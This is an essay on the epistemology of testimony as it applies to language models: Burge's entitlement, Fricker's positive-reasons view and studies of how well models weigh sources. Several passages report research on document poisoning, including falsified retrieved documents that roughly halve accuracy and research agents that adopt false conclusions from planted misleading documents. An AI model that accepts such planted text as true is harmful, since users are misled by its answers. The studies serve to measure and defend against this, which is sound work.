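Burge's account of warrant sets a further condition on entitlement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes as the product of a reliable natural ability to form beliefs, when that ability is working well. Graham explains that for Burge anything with a function, such as a heart or a tick searching for blood, can perform it well or badly, but an entitlement arises only if the function is to form true beliefs. Burge denies that this function can be reduced to a biological one, because natural selection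 favors what meets an organism's needs, whether or not that involves true beliefs.

The same could be said of a model's training. The loss on a reading exercise depends on whether the model produces the target answer, which may be false. Developers may intend the model to give true answers, and perhaps that intention gives its reading the right function, as a watchmaker's intention gives a watch the function of keeping time. But a watch has no beliefs, so having such a function doesn't show that a model has them. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, many of the models' acceptances were not even beliefs in the working sense. There is no good case yet that a model is entitled to accept a document, though Burge's account does not rule it out.

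A developer can decide how a model should treat documents without settling this question. A smoke alarm has no beliefs, so it cannot be entitled to believe that there is a fire, but an engineer can have excellent reasons for making it ring at the first trace of smoke. Similarly, accepting documents by default could be a good policy to build into a model even if the model is not entitled to believe anything.

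Believing documents could also be a bad policy for a model that is entitled to believe them. A newcomer who doesn't know that her town is full of habitual liars is entitled to believe her neighbours, but a developer who did know would be foolish to build a trusting model for use there, even though the model would be blameless.

If a model correctly passes on the reporter's news that the factory has closed, the user's belief can draw on the reporter's warrant as well as the user's own. The user might therefore come to know this even if the model knows nothing.

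### The five documents

The table gives the result for a reader who meets Burge's conditions or a model built to follow the same rule.

| Document | Who presents it as true? | What the principle permits |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The parties, for its statements of fact; the user, for its being her lease | Accepting both by default; a summary only needs reporting |
| News page | The reporter and the publisher | Accepting it by default, once the date is clear |
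| Tool output | Nobody in the ordinary sense | Accepting the total, if Burge is right about computers; a measurement needs other support |
| Short story | Nobody | Reporting only |
| Altered passage | Nobody, though it looks like an ordinary claim | Reporting only, for a reader who knows whom the United States fought |

Of the five documents, only the news page is entirely testimony, and only if a person or organisation vouches for the text. How the principle applies to the altered passage depends on how familiar the subject is. A reader who firmly knows that the United States fought Germany has a stronger reason to reject "Taiwan" than the passage gives for accepting it. If the researchers had changed the birthplace of an obscure botanist, the reader would have no such reason. Burge's original wording would still not cover the false birthplace, because nobody asserted it, but a reader who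 cannot tell that nobody asserted it cannot apply this restriction. Graham's version would entitle that reader to believe the false birthplace.

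## What does it mean to demand positive reasons first?

Suppose someone reads on a web page that an obscure botanist was born in Leeds, and she has never heard of the botanist or the website. Under the positive-reasons requirement, she should not believe this until she has some reason to think the website gets such things right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the requirement as two conditions. A hearer has a right to believe what a speaker says if, and only if:

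1. she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony; and
2. she has no undefeated defeater, meaning no reason for doubt that her other evidence fails to answer.

Burge would accept the second condition. The word "ultimately" in the first means that if the reader trusts the website because a librarian recommended it, she also needs a reason to trust the librarian, and the chain of reasons has to end in something she perceived, remembered or worked out for herself. Reductionists are called that because they reduce the right to believe testimony to perception, memory and reasoning.

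### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

Philosophers usually trace the requirement to David Hume, who discussed testimony in a chapter on miracles in 1748. In its *global* version, a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Suppose a friend says he has a puppy. The hearer perceives that the friend said so, remembers that people have mostly been right, and infers that the friend probably has one.

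The *local* version concerns only the particular speaker and occasion. Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defends one such version in *Against Gullibility*. She counts a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere and competent, where competence means that the statement would be true if the speaker sincerely made it. So someone who is wrong about many things can still be trustworthy about what she had for breakfast, and a usually reliable person may not be trustworthy about a quarrel in which she is emotionally involved.

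Fricker treats trustworthiness as a fact about the speaker, so a hearer cannot establish it merely by already knowing that a statement is true. A model that has stored the fact that the United States fought Germany can confirm a passage that says so, but it has not learned the fact from the passage. However, if it confirms many of an author's statements this way, it gains a reason to believe the author on other matters.

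Fricker requires hearers to monitor speakers closely enough to notice any signs of untrustworthiness, but not to investigate everyone they talk to. Much of this monitoring happens unconsciously. While monitoring, a hearer may presume that the speaker is sincere, and also that the speaker is competent on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names and workplaces. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

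In Fricker's view, these presumptions hold only because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and people are nearly always right about everyday things. They would not hold in a community where this was not true. So we can't extend them to web pages or machine-written text without checking whether similar facts hold there.

### The blogger and the alien diary

The main argument for demanding positive reasons is that default acceptance makes people gullible. Fricker calls a general right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". People often say false things, especially on certain subjects, so someone's word alone seems a poor reason to believe something.

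The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a later paper by Fricker with an example in which someone reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no reason to doubt the claim or to trust the blogger. Believing the claim seems irresponsible, but default acceptance appears to allow it.

Jennifer Lackey gives an example that Perrine quotes and then argues against in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. After reading the first page, he believes that tigers ate some of the alien's fellow explorers. Lackey stipulates that the report is true and reliable, but she thinks Sam would be irrational to believe it. For all he knows, these aliens routinely deceive others, their diaries are what humans would call science fiction, or they write in "Twenglish",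 which looks like English but uses "not" to affirm things.

Perrine replies that Sam has a defeater. As an adult, Sam knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. His experience of people lets him dismiss most of these when the speaker is human, but he knows he has no experience of aliens. He should therefore doubt the diary, and this doubt removes the entitlement that Burge's principle gives him.

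Perrine uses two variations on the story to answer a possible objection, that this still requires positive reasons because Sam's problem is his lack of evidence about aliens. In one, Sam finds a similar book without seeing who dropped it, and reasonably assumes that a person wrote it. In the other, Sam is four years old and does not yet know how testimony can fail. Perrine thinks that Sam can learn about the tigers from the book in both cases, although he still has no evidence that aliens are reliable. So a lack of evidence is not enough to create a defeater. Sam must also recognise that the source is unfamiliar and know what could be wrong with it.

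The variations show that the two rules differ, but that the difference rarely matters to an experienced hearer. Perrine accepts that adults face a higher standard than children because they know more about testimony. A language model has read about many hoaxes, forgeries and honest mistakes, so in this respect it is closer to the adult Sam than to the child. If it encountered a wholly unfamiliar kind of source, it should probably withhold belief under both rules.

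*What's Wrong With Testimony?* by Graham makes a similar point about social media and other online sources. These examples seem to count against default acceptance because readers already have good reasons to distrust such sources, and those reasons are defeaters. This is a good answer for readers who know what anonymous blogs are like, but it is less clear whether a reader who knew nothing about the internet would be entitled to believe the blogger or merely blameless for doing so.

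### Can anyone meet the requirement?

The oldest objection to the global version is that it is circular. A person might ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, and ask Carly whether Bill does, but to check Carly she must go back to Alice or ask someone else. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody has the time or resources to avoid this circle by personally checking enough history, medicine and biology.

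Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless but thinks hearers only need to judge the particular speaker they are hearing from. She counts a check on that speaker as non-circular if it does not rely on the speaker's own testimony. This is much easier than avoiding all testimony, because Bill's testimony can support trusting Alice.

Graham objects that a hearer who trusts Alice because of what Bill said must also have a right to believe Bill, and that the natural explanation is that she may believe him by default. Fricker would answer that beliefs can support one another as parts of a coherent whole. She grants that everyone begins by simply trusting other people, but sees no need to justify all the resulting beliefs at once from outside that whole.

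The local version also has difficulties. A traveller in a new country asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe him, although she knows almost nothing about him or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Tim Kenyon replied in 2013 that a hearer can draw on the context even when she knows little about the speaker. For example, the man may be carrying shopping, which suggests that he lives nearby, and he has no obvious reason to mislead her. A paragraph pasted into a model's input without a title, date or author offers much less of such context.

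Three-year-olds are another difficulty because they have not lived long enough to confirm that their parents are usually right. In 1995 Fricker exempted children from the requirement while they are still developing. Perrine notes that Lackey instead cites studies to argue that even young children can appreciate reasons for trusting someone.

### How well people detect lies

Monitoring is worthwhile only if it works. In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) cites a 2006 review of 384 research samples, in which Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found accuracy within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing. Professionals and people who had known the speaker for a long time did little better.

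*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) uses such findings to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. The philosopher Joseph Shieber has also used evidence from psychology to argue against the positive-reasons requirement.

Some arithmetic shows why poor lie detectors gain so little. Suppose that a hearer judges both truths and lies with 57% accuracy, which Michaelian generously assumed, and that 900 of every 1,000 statements she hears are true. She accepts 513 truths and 43 lies, so about 92% of her new beliefs are true. If she had believed everything, 90% would have been true, so she gains two percentage points but rejects 387 true statements.

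If only half the statements were true, monitoring would raise the figure from 50% to 57%, which is still poor. Michaelian concluded that wherever people are honest enough for monitoring to be reliable, blind trust is reliable too. This fits an experiment by Timothy Levine and colleagues, in which volunteers tended to judge speakers truthful and were most accurate when 75% of the statements were honest and least accurate when 25% were.

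Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people nevertheless have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Some of these, such as moral judgement and alertness to cheating, may be the ones people use to choose whom to cooperate with. People can also compare a message with what they already know. Herbert accepts that the video experiments do not test this kind of check, since they measure how well people judge fidgeting, eye movements and tone of voice.

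These experiments reveal little about how well a reader could monitor a document, which has no face or voice. They count against Fricker's claim that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, but not against her demand that hearers know something about a speaker's competence. A reader can check whether a document contradicts itself or is out of date, and whether its author was in a position to know.

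The experiments also don't show how honest documents are. Graham cites evidence that most people lie only once or twice a day, usually to ease social relations, and Herbert attributes this honesty largely to social norms. Liars risk shame, resentment and loss of reputation. Someone who publishes anonymously risks much less, so we can't assume anonymous web pages are as honest as conversation.

### Sharing the work between speaker and hearer

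In *It takes two to tango*, Lackey (2006) found only two general positions in the debate and proposed one between them. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the hearer needs some reasons that do not rest on testimony, but they only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must also be a reliable reporter. Sam therefore cannot learn from the diary, however reliable it is, because he has no reason to trust it. The traveller can learn from the stranger if her weak reasons are good enough and he knows where the hotel is.

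Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson proposed a different compromise in 2006. Under their *monitored default*, a hearer needs no positive reasons but has to stay alert for defeaters. Goldberg illustrates the need for alertness with Polyanna, who believes whatever people tell her and never considers that they might be lying or mistaken. When Erika tells her something she has no reason to doubt, Polyanna believes it, but she would have believed it even with excellent reasons for doubt. Goldberg concludes that her belief is not justified. He suggests that most people avoid her mistake by constantly, and largely unconsciously, checking what they hear for conflicts with what they already believe.

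Fricker argued in 1994 that a duty to keep looking for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker, so a right to trust that comes with this duty is not really a default. Graham disagrees, because a hearer who monitors looks only for reasons against believing the speaker. The two views give different results when a stranger explains a point of tax law and shows no sign of being dishonest or confused. The hearer may believe the stranger under a monitored default, but on Fricker's view the hearer must first know something about the stranger's competence in tax law, because people are often wrong about it.

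Herbert doubts that an appeal to reliability can show that knowledge requires monitoring. If nearly everyone around Polyanna tells the truth, nearly all her beliefs will be true without it. Even if monitoring would make her more reliable, she might already be reliable enough to have knowledge. Herbert compares her to people with good eyesight in a future where anyone can get spectacles that give better vision than the naked eye. People who didn't wear the spectacles would still know what they saw. He concludes that a defender of monitoring must appeal to something else, such as the irrationality of ignoring counterevidence. Even if a model could have knowledge without monitoring, a developer could have good reason to add it to reduce the model's mistakes.

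Christopoulos (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, makes the requirement depend on the situation. He defines the friendliness of a setting as its perceived safety from error divided by what is at stake for the hearer, and demands positive reasons only when friendliness falls below a threshold. Someone at a bus stop could then believe a stranger who says the bus has not come yet, but might need positive reasons to accept a life-changing diagnosis.

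### A reader that has only texts

Someone who doubts a report that it is raining can look out of the window. But suppose a user asks a language model trained only on text why it trusts the national weather service. The model may give good reasons, such as the service's satellites and its long record of accurate forecasts. Under the strict form of the requirement, none of these count, because they come from other texts, like the rest of the model's stored knowledge. Many current models also learn from photographs, which are not testimony, but the captions that identify what the photographs show usually are.

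People also depend on testimony for most of what they know, as Coady pointed out, but they can check some of it themselves. A child whose father says there is milk in the fridge can open the door and see. By doing this with many people and many everyday subjects, she can gather a modest amount of evidence that does not come from anyone's word. A text-trained model has no such evidence, so the circularity objection is much stronger in its case.

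The strict requirement would also be lopsided, because it excludes positive reasons that rest on testimony but not defeaters that do. For example, what an optometrist tells a patient can give her a reason to distrust her eyesight. A text-trained model could therefore have many reasons to disbelieve documents and none to believe them, so it could report their contents but never accept them.

Fricker's test is easier to pass, because the model could judge the weather service by what other people have written about it. But Graham's question then applies to those other texts, since something must give the model a right to rely on them. The question has three promising answers.

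*Agreement.* That two texts agree is a fact the model can establish by comparing them, without taking either author's word for it. Suppose that a question has ten possible answers, that each of two authors is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If the authors agree, the probability that they are right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²/9) ≈ 95%

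This result assumes that each author is more reliable than chance and that neither copied the other. If each were right only 10% of the time, which is no better than chance, their agreement would leave the probability at 10%. If the second author had copied the first, the probability would stay at 60%. Copying sometimes leaves traces, such as shared misprints, but texts can also agree for other reasons unrelated to truth. For example, thousands of texts place the fictional Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street. Agreement can therefore strengthen trust in texts only if there is some initial trust.

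A model that can run code or use other tools can check some of a document's claims itself. If a document states that 65,537 is prime, the model can test the claim. If a software manual says that a function sorts a list, the model can run the function. On Burge's view of computers as resources for reasoning, such a check does not rest on testimony. If the model confirmed twenty statements in a manual, the manual would have the kind of track record that Hume and Fricker accept as a reason to trust the rest.

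However, a record of accuracy would support trusting only similar statements. A manual that is right about the functions it describes may be wrong about the company's history, and a dishonest author could be accurate wherever a reader might check. Many tools, such as search engines, also return more testimony. A thermometer reading is not testimony, but the model probably relies on testimony to know that the number comes from a working thermometer in Oslo. A person in Oslo could at least compare the reading with how cold it felt.

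*Feedback during training.* Training can teach a model to recognise accurate sources, as in the experiment with reliable and unreliable definitions. How well current models do this has to be measured. This ability might be enough for philosophers who, like Graham, care mainly about reliability. Fricker also wants the hearer to be able to defend the belief. She allows a hearer to say that she "can tell" when someone is insincere without knowing how, provided the hearer knows that she has this ability. A model could have some evidence of such an ability if it had checked its own earlier judgements with code. But if it knew of the ability only from its developer's published test results, it would be relying on testimony again.

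The value of feedback also depends on where the correct answers come from. Whether a program passes its tests does not depend on the contents of any document. But in gold-context data, the answer key often comes from the passage itself, so the feedback gives no independent reason to trust passages.

A developer is in a better position than the model to get positive reasons for trusting a source. An engineer at a shop can count the stock on the shelves, compare it with a sample of entries in the stock database, and build a model that accepts the database if the two match. The engineer then has positive reasons that do not rest on testimony, even though the model has only the engineer's word. Those reasons may be the ones that matter if the question is which policy to build into a model rather than what the model itself is entitled to believe. But an engineer can check only sources chosen in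 advance. When a search returns a page from a website the engineer has not checked, the model has to judge the page by its contents and other texts.

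## Can present models tell reliable documents from unreliable ones?

Neither the positive-reasons requirement, which involves picking out sources that deserve belief, nor the monitored default, which involves noticing those that don't, would help a model that could not tell good sources from bad. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 13 models, using nearly 670,000 trials.

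### A test with 132 news sites

In each trial, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model what answer a particular news site had given and asked it to answer again. The site's answer was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

The 132 sites were divided equally among six groups, one for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity. The reliability scores combined several established rating schemes that largely agree with one another. In the experiment, reliable sites made false claims as often as unreliable ones, so the researchers could measure a model's response to the source separately from its response to the claim.

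*Source discernment* means changing one's answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure it as the rank correlation between the site's reliability score and the size of the change, |P₁ − P₂|, where P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ its second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model always changed its answer more for a more reliable site, and 0 would mean that reliability made no difference.

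*Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the improvement that the claim offers:

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Here T is the true answer and C is the claimed one. Suppose the true answer is 40 and a site claims 80. If a model first answered 100, the improvement is 60 − 40 = 20, so moving towards the claim would help. If it first answered 50, the improvement is 10 − 40 = −30, so it should keep its first answer.

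Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 in every model. Truth discernment varied much more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was negative because it changed its answer more for harmful claims than for helpful ones. When the model's first answer was correct and the claim was false, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its answer least often (53% of the time) and GPT-5 most often (92%).

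Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared larger models with smaller ones from the same developer, and newer models with older ones. The larger and newer models had better truth discernment and kept more of their correct answers, but they were no better at source discernment. GPT-5 scored 0.03 on source discernment, lower than the older GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a model with more knowledge and better reasoning can more easily see that a number is implausible, whereas judging a news site requires information about that particular site.

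Popularity and reliability both had very small effects on the models, though the effect of popularity was about twice as large (a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for reliability). The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

These correlations may understate what the models can do. Some answers are in the millions and others are percentages, so the size of a change depends heavily on the question. In about 48% of trials, the model also kept its original answer, often because it was already right.

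A second measure avoids the problem of scale by comparing two sites that made the same kind of claim, true or false, about the same question. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51 or 52% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half. A model that could perfectly tell reliable sites from unreliable ones would have scored 75% even if half of the comparisons had been ties.

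Another possible explanation for the low source discernment is that the models had only the user's word for what the site said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that each model had found the site's answer in its own web search. Source discernment stayed close to zero.

### What later models do with a source's name

The newest model in that test was GPT-5. Studies of later models have measured related abilities, with mixed results. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) tested whether models give less weight to hearsay. The models estimated how likely a conclusion was, with and without an additional relevant sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the additional sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

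In 13 of 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate moved 2 to 9 percentage points less when the sentence was hearsay. The total movement was 16 to 29 points, so the discount was modest, though nobody knows how large it should have been. These three models also moved their estimates in the wrong direction more often with hearsay, which a sensible discount would not cause. The hearsay came from an unnamed "someone", so the test does not show whether the models can tell one named source from another.

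Models treat named sources differently. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to find products, hotels or academic papers on the web. When two results met the same requirements, every model favoured some websites over others, and the models largely agreed on which. Most preferred Booking.com, for example, and many avoided Expedia.

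These preferences often outweighed the quality of the results. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the better result came from the preferred site, the model chose the worse one about 2% of the time. Putting a preferred site's name on a result without changing its content made models more likely to choose it. An earlier study of twelve models, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), found that such preferences persisted even when the prompt told the models to avoid them.

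Preferring one source over another is useful only if the preferred source is more reliable, and some of the models' preferences do look reasonable. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models had no stored knowledge of the facts or the sources, so they could only go by the type of source. They generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

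This ranking is crude but defensible. However, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse a model's preference, though repetition adds no evidence. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, much as the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested favoured popular sites.

A model can therefore correctly rate a government registry as usually more reliable than a stranger and still be unable to identify the more reliable of two news sites. The second task is harder because both sites look like newspapers and differ in how accurate their past reporting has been.

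### Two river forecasters

The input can also include a source's track record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) describes an imaginary village where two people, Oren and Teo, predict each week which of two levels the river will reach. A log of 20 weeks shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10, no better than chance. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various new claims were.

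All six models gave a new river forecast a higher rating when it came from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5. A person who took the log at face value, and otherwise thought the two levels equally likely, would give the forecasts 90% and 50%, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, but GPT-5's difference was only about half as large, at 19.3 points.

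Guan also tested how far the trust extends. Five of the models trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a recurring fever. When the same person blamed the fever on spirits of the burial ground, a better forecasting record added less than 6 points. Llama 3.3 hardly used the record for anything except further river forecasts.

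To test whether spirits were too implausible to the models for any endorsement to matter, Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. This made the spiritual claims much more plausible to the models. The gap closed in Qwen3.5 but remained in the other four.

The models' answers also depended on how the forecaster said he made his forecasts. All six gave the better forecaster's record less weight on natural causes when he said that a river spirit supplied his forecasts than when he said he read a marked post in the water. This resembles Fricker's view that a speaker can be trustworthy on one subject and not on another. It is also close to common sense, although applying a river forecaster's record to the causes of a fever gives it rather too much weight.

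### Advice from a dog

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt describes the source's reliability outright. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. The professor had the most influence. The dog had nearly as much as the friend, and one model wrote in its reasoning that it had to "trust the Dog's intuition".

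In a further experiment, the prompt stated how often the source was right. The correct response follows from probability theory. Suppose that a question has four options and that the source is right with probability *r*, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. Hearing it name an option should multiply the odds on that option by

3r / (1 − r)

If the source is right half the time, the odds of the suggested option triple, so a probability of 25% rises to 50%. At *r* = 25%, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing, because the source is no more accurate than guessing. Below 25%, the model should lower the suggested option's probability, to zero if the source is never right.

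Guo and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a small Gemma 4 model. Both moved substantially towards the suggested option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. They moved away from an option when the prompt described it as wrong, so they could respond to negative hints. Warnings not to trust a quoted text weakened its influence but did not remove it.

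These are among the smallest models in current use, and larger ones probably do better. But the results at least show that a model can read a statement about reliability and fail to draw the obvious conclusion.

### Training a model to doubt

In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often failed to treat an explanation as weak evidence when it reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. The paper suggests that this is because the models saw so little unreliable text in training. This suggestion fits the earlier arithmetic for gold-context data.

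Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, had already tried adding false documents to the training data. They used FiD, a system that reads several retrieved documents before answering, and made the false documents by swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had. They also trained a small additional component, a *discriminator*, to label each document as original or falsified. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly as the share of falsified documents rises.

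| System | None falsified | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with discriminator | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 told FiD's labels | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

FiD's accuracy fell by more than half when about a third of the documents were false. GPT-3.5 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly with no documents, which was better than it did when about a third of them were false. The discriminator restored some of the lost accuracy in both systems and barely reduced FiD's accuracy when every document was genuine.

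When a quarter of the documents were false, the discriminator caught 64.8% of the false ones (its recall), and 95.8% of the documents it flagged were false (its precision). Out of 1,000 documents, 250 of them false, it would catch about 162 and wrongly flag about 7 genuine ones. Hong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a few examples and asked it to identify the false documents itself. At its measured rates, GPT-3.5 would catch about 127 of the 250 false documents and wrongly flag 267 of the 750 genuine ones.

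A model can therefore learn to discount false documents if its training data contain examples labelled as false. But swapping names often leaves traces, and the discriminator may have learned to spot the swaps rather than falsehood in general. The researchers recognised that swapped names are unrealistic and had GPT-4 write more natural false documents, which were a harder test. The discriminator also classifies a document by its contents, so it would not help with a well-written lie about a subject on which the model has no other information.

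In such cases a model would have to learn from a source's record, and rewarding it for correct answers is not enough to teach it to do so. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a problem, two other models' solutions to it, and a record of five earlier rounds in which one of those two models had always been right and the other always wrong. They trained the small models with rewards for correct final answers. After this training, one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, solved 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems.

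To test whether the model was using the advisers' records, the researchers reversed the advisers' roles at test time, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record would have answered incorrectly. Accuracy dropped only to 81.1%, so the model was mostly comparing the solutions. When both advisers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%. During training, trusting the better record and picking the more convincing solution had both led to the right answer, so the model could earn the reward without learning to use the records.

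Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first read only the record and earned a separate reward for naming the more reliable adviser. It saw the new problem and the advisers' solutions only afterwards. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 100%. Adding the reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 75.7%, because the model learned to guess who was reliable from the current solutions instead of the record.

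The leading larger models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, identified the reliable adviser from its record more than 85% of the time without any of this training. When the other advisers were deliberately misleading, having to judge the advisers first also usually improved the models' final answers. The two test sets were small, however, with 40 and 90 questions.

### Sources that proved reliable in training

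In all these experiments the record is part of the input. A model trained on years of news might instead learn from that training which sources tend to be right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* tested this with another version of its experiment on reliable and unreliable definitions. In this version, the definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and the questions about them were separate training examples for a model with 2.8 billion weights. One random string marked the reliable definitions and another marked the unreliable ones.

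They then trained the model on new statements with both strings, without questions that could confirm or refute them. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements carried the first string than when they carried the second. It had absorbed more from the source that had proved reliable, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. The effect was stronger in larger models.

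But the difference was small, and in one test the model learned even more from statements marked with a third string it had never seen. The experiment also concerns what a model stores in its weights, not what it does with a document it is given.

Training can also teach an unhelpful kind of trust. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of search results, rewarding them for choosing the better one. If one website supplied the better result more often, the models came to prefer that website, and balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference. It is reasonable for a model to learn that a site is usually better, but it is a mistake for it to choose that site's result when the text it has been given shows that the result is worse.

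Guo and colleagues gave a very small model two kinds of hint, one informative and one not, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model learned to follow both, though it still gave more weight to the informative one. Developers who reward a model for agreeing with whatever text it receives may similarly be teaching it to trust worthless sources.

### Do models lack knowledge of sources, or fail to use it?

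Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to separate these two problems with a different prompt. They asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer, and to change its answer more for more reliable sites. Source discernment rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. The prompt contained no information about the sites, so the models must already have had some that they were not using.

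The models' ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with the published scores. How much the models changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, where perfect use of the ratings would have given 1. If reliability affected the answers only through the ratings, multiplying the two correlations would give a rough estimate of source discernment, 0.19. On this estimate, perfect ratings would raise discernment to 0.46 and perfect use of the present ratings would raise it to 0.41, so neither improvement would be enough alone.

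The measured value of 0.09 is less than half of that estimate. One possible reason is that the models rated each site after seeing its claim. An absurd number could lead a model both to rate the site lower and to keep its first answer, so the two would be correlated even if the model ignored the source. In that case, 0.46 overstates how well models use the information they have. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would settle this.

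Further evidence suggests that models fail to use their judgements of credibility. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model clearly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing between tables.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in research agents, which search the web at length and write reports. Models consistently classified a set of planted documents as misleading when asked to check them, but agents that found the same documents during research sometimes adopted their false conclusions. Checks before and after the research made this less common but did not eliminate it.

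Asking a model to rate its documents first does not always help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a small open model assess how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers, and the model's score on a test of truthfulness rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Models lack knowledge about little-known sites, so a better prompt cannot draw it out. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama gave witneygazette.com a medium credibility rating because the name suggested a local newspaper in Oxfordshire. Professional raters considered the site highly credible, and the researchers say it was not a local news site. Llama correctly gave another site a low rating, but only because it had no information about the site.

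Most of the larger models in Guan's experiment made good use of a record they were shown, while the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made almost no use of what they had learned about news sites in training. This suggests that the problem with familiar sources is mainly that models don't use what they know, and that stating a source's record in the prompt would often help. For an unfamiliar website, someone would first have to compile the record.

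## Does it matter that the habit came from training?

Suppose a man believes that it is dangerous to swim after lunch, then learns that his parents told him so only because they wanted a quiet hour on the beach. He has lost his only reason for thinking it dangerous, although he has not learned that it is safe. Someone who reasons this way is making a *debunking argument*. They explain why a person holds a belief without assuming that the belief is true, and conclude that it lacks support.

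A debunking argument against a model's trust in documents runs as follows:

1. The model accepts supplied documents because its training rewarded answers that agreed with the passage.
2. That reward did not depend on whether passages outside the training data are true.
3. A habit that arose without regard to whether documents are true is no sign that accepting them is warranted.
4. So the model's habit gives no support to the claim that accepting documents is warranted.

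"Reward" here covers any training signal, including a low loss.

### Is the habit evidence of anything?

Reading exercises are only one cause of the habit, since the models that Lee and colleagues tuned without passages also accepted many false answers. Pretraining contributes too, and Kim and colleagues found with their small models that it is somewhat sensitive to error. If a model still trusts documents after pretraining on ordinary text, this may be partly because those texts rarely contradict one another. The debunking argument is therefore strongest against whatever share of the habit comes from gold-context data.

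The reward depended only on passages in the training data, but people also learn from limited experience. A child who burns her hand learns about stoves from just one. A more serious objection is that the reward did not depend on whether the passages in the data were true. In SQuAD, the target was whatever the worker had highlighted, true or not.

Probability theory shows why this matters. Let T be the hypothesis that most of the documents a model will meet are true, and let A be the fact that the model accepts documents. Then

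P(T | A) / P(not T | A) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)]

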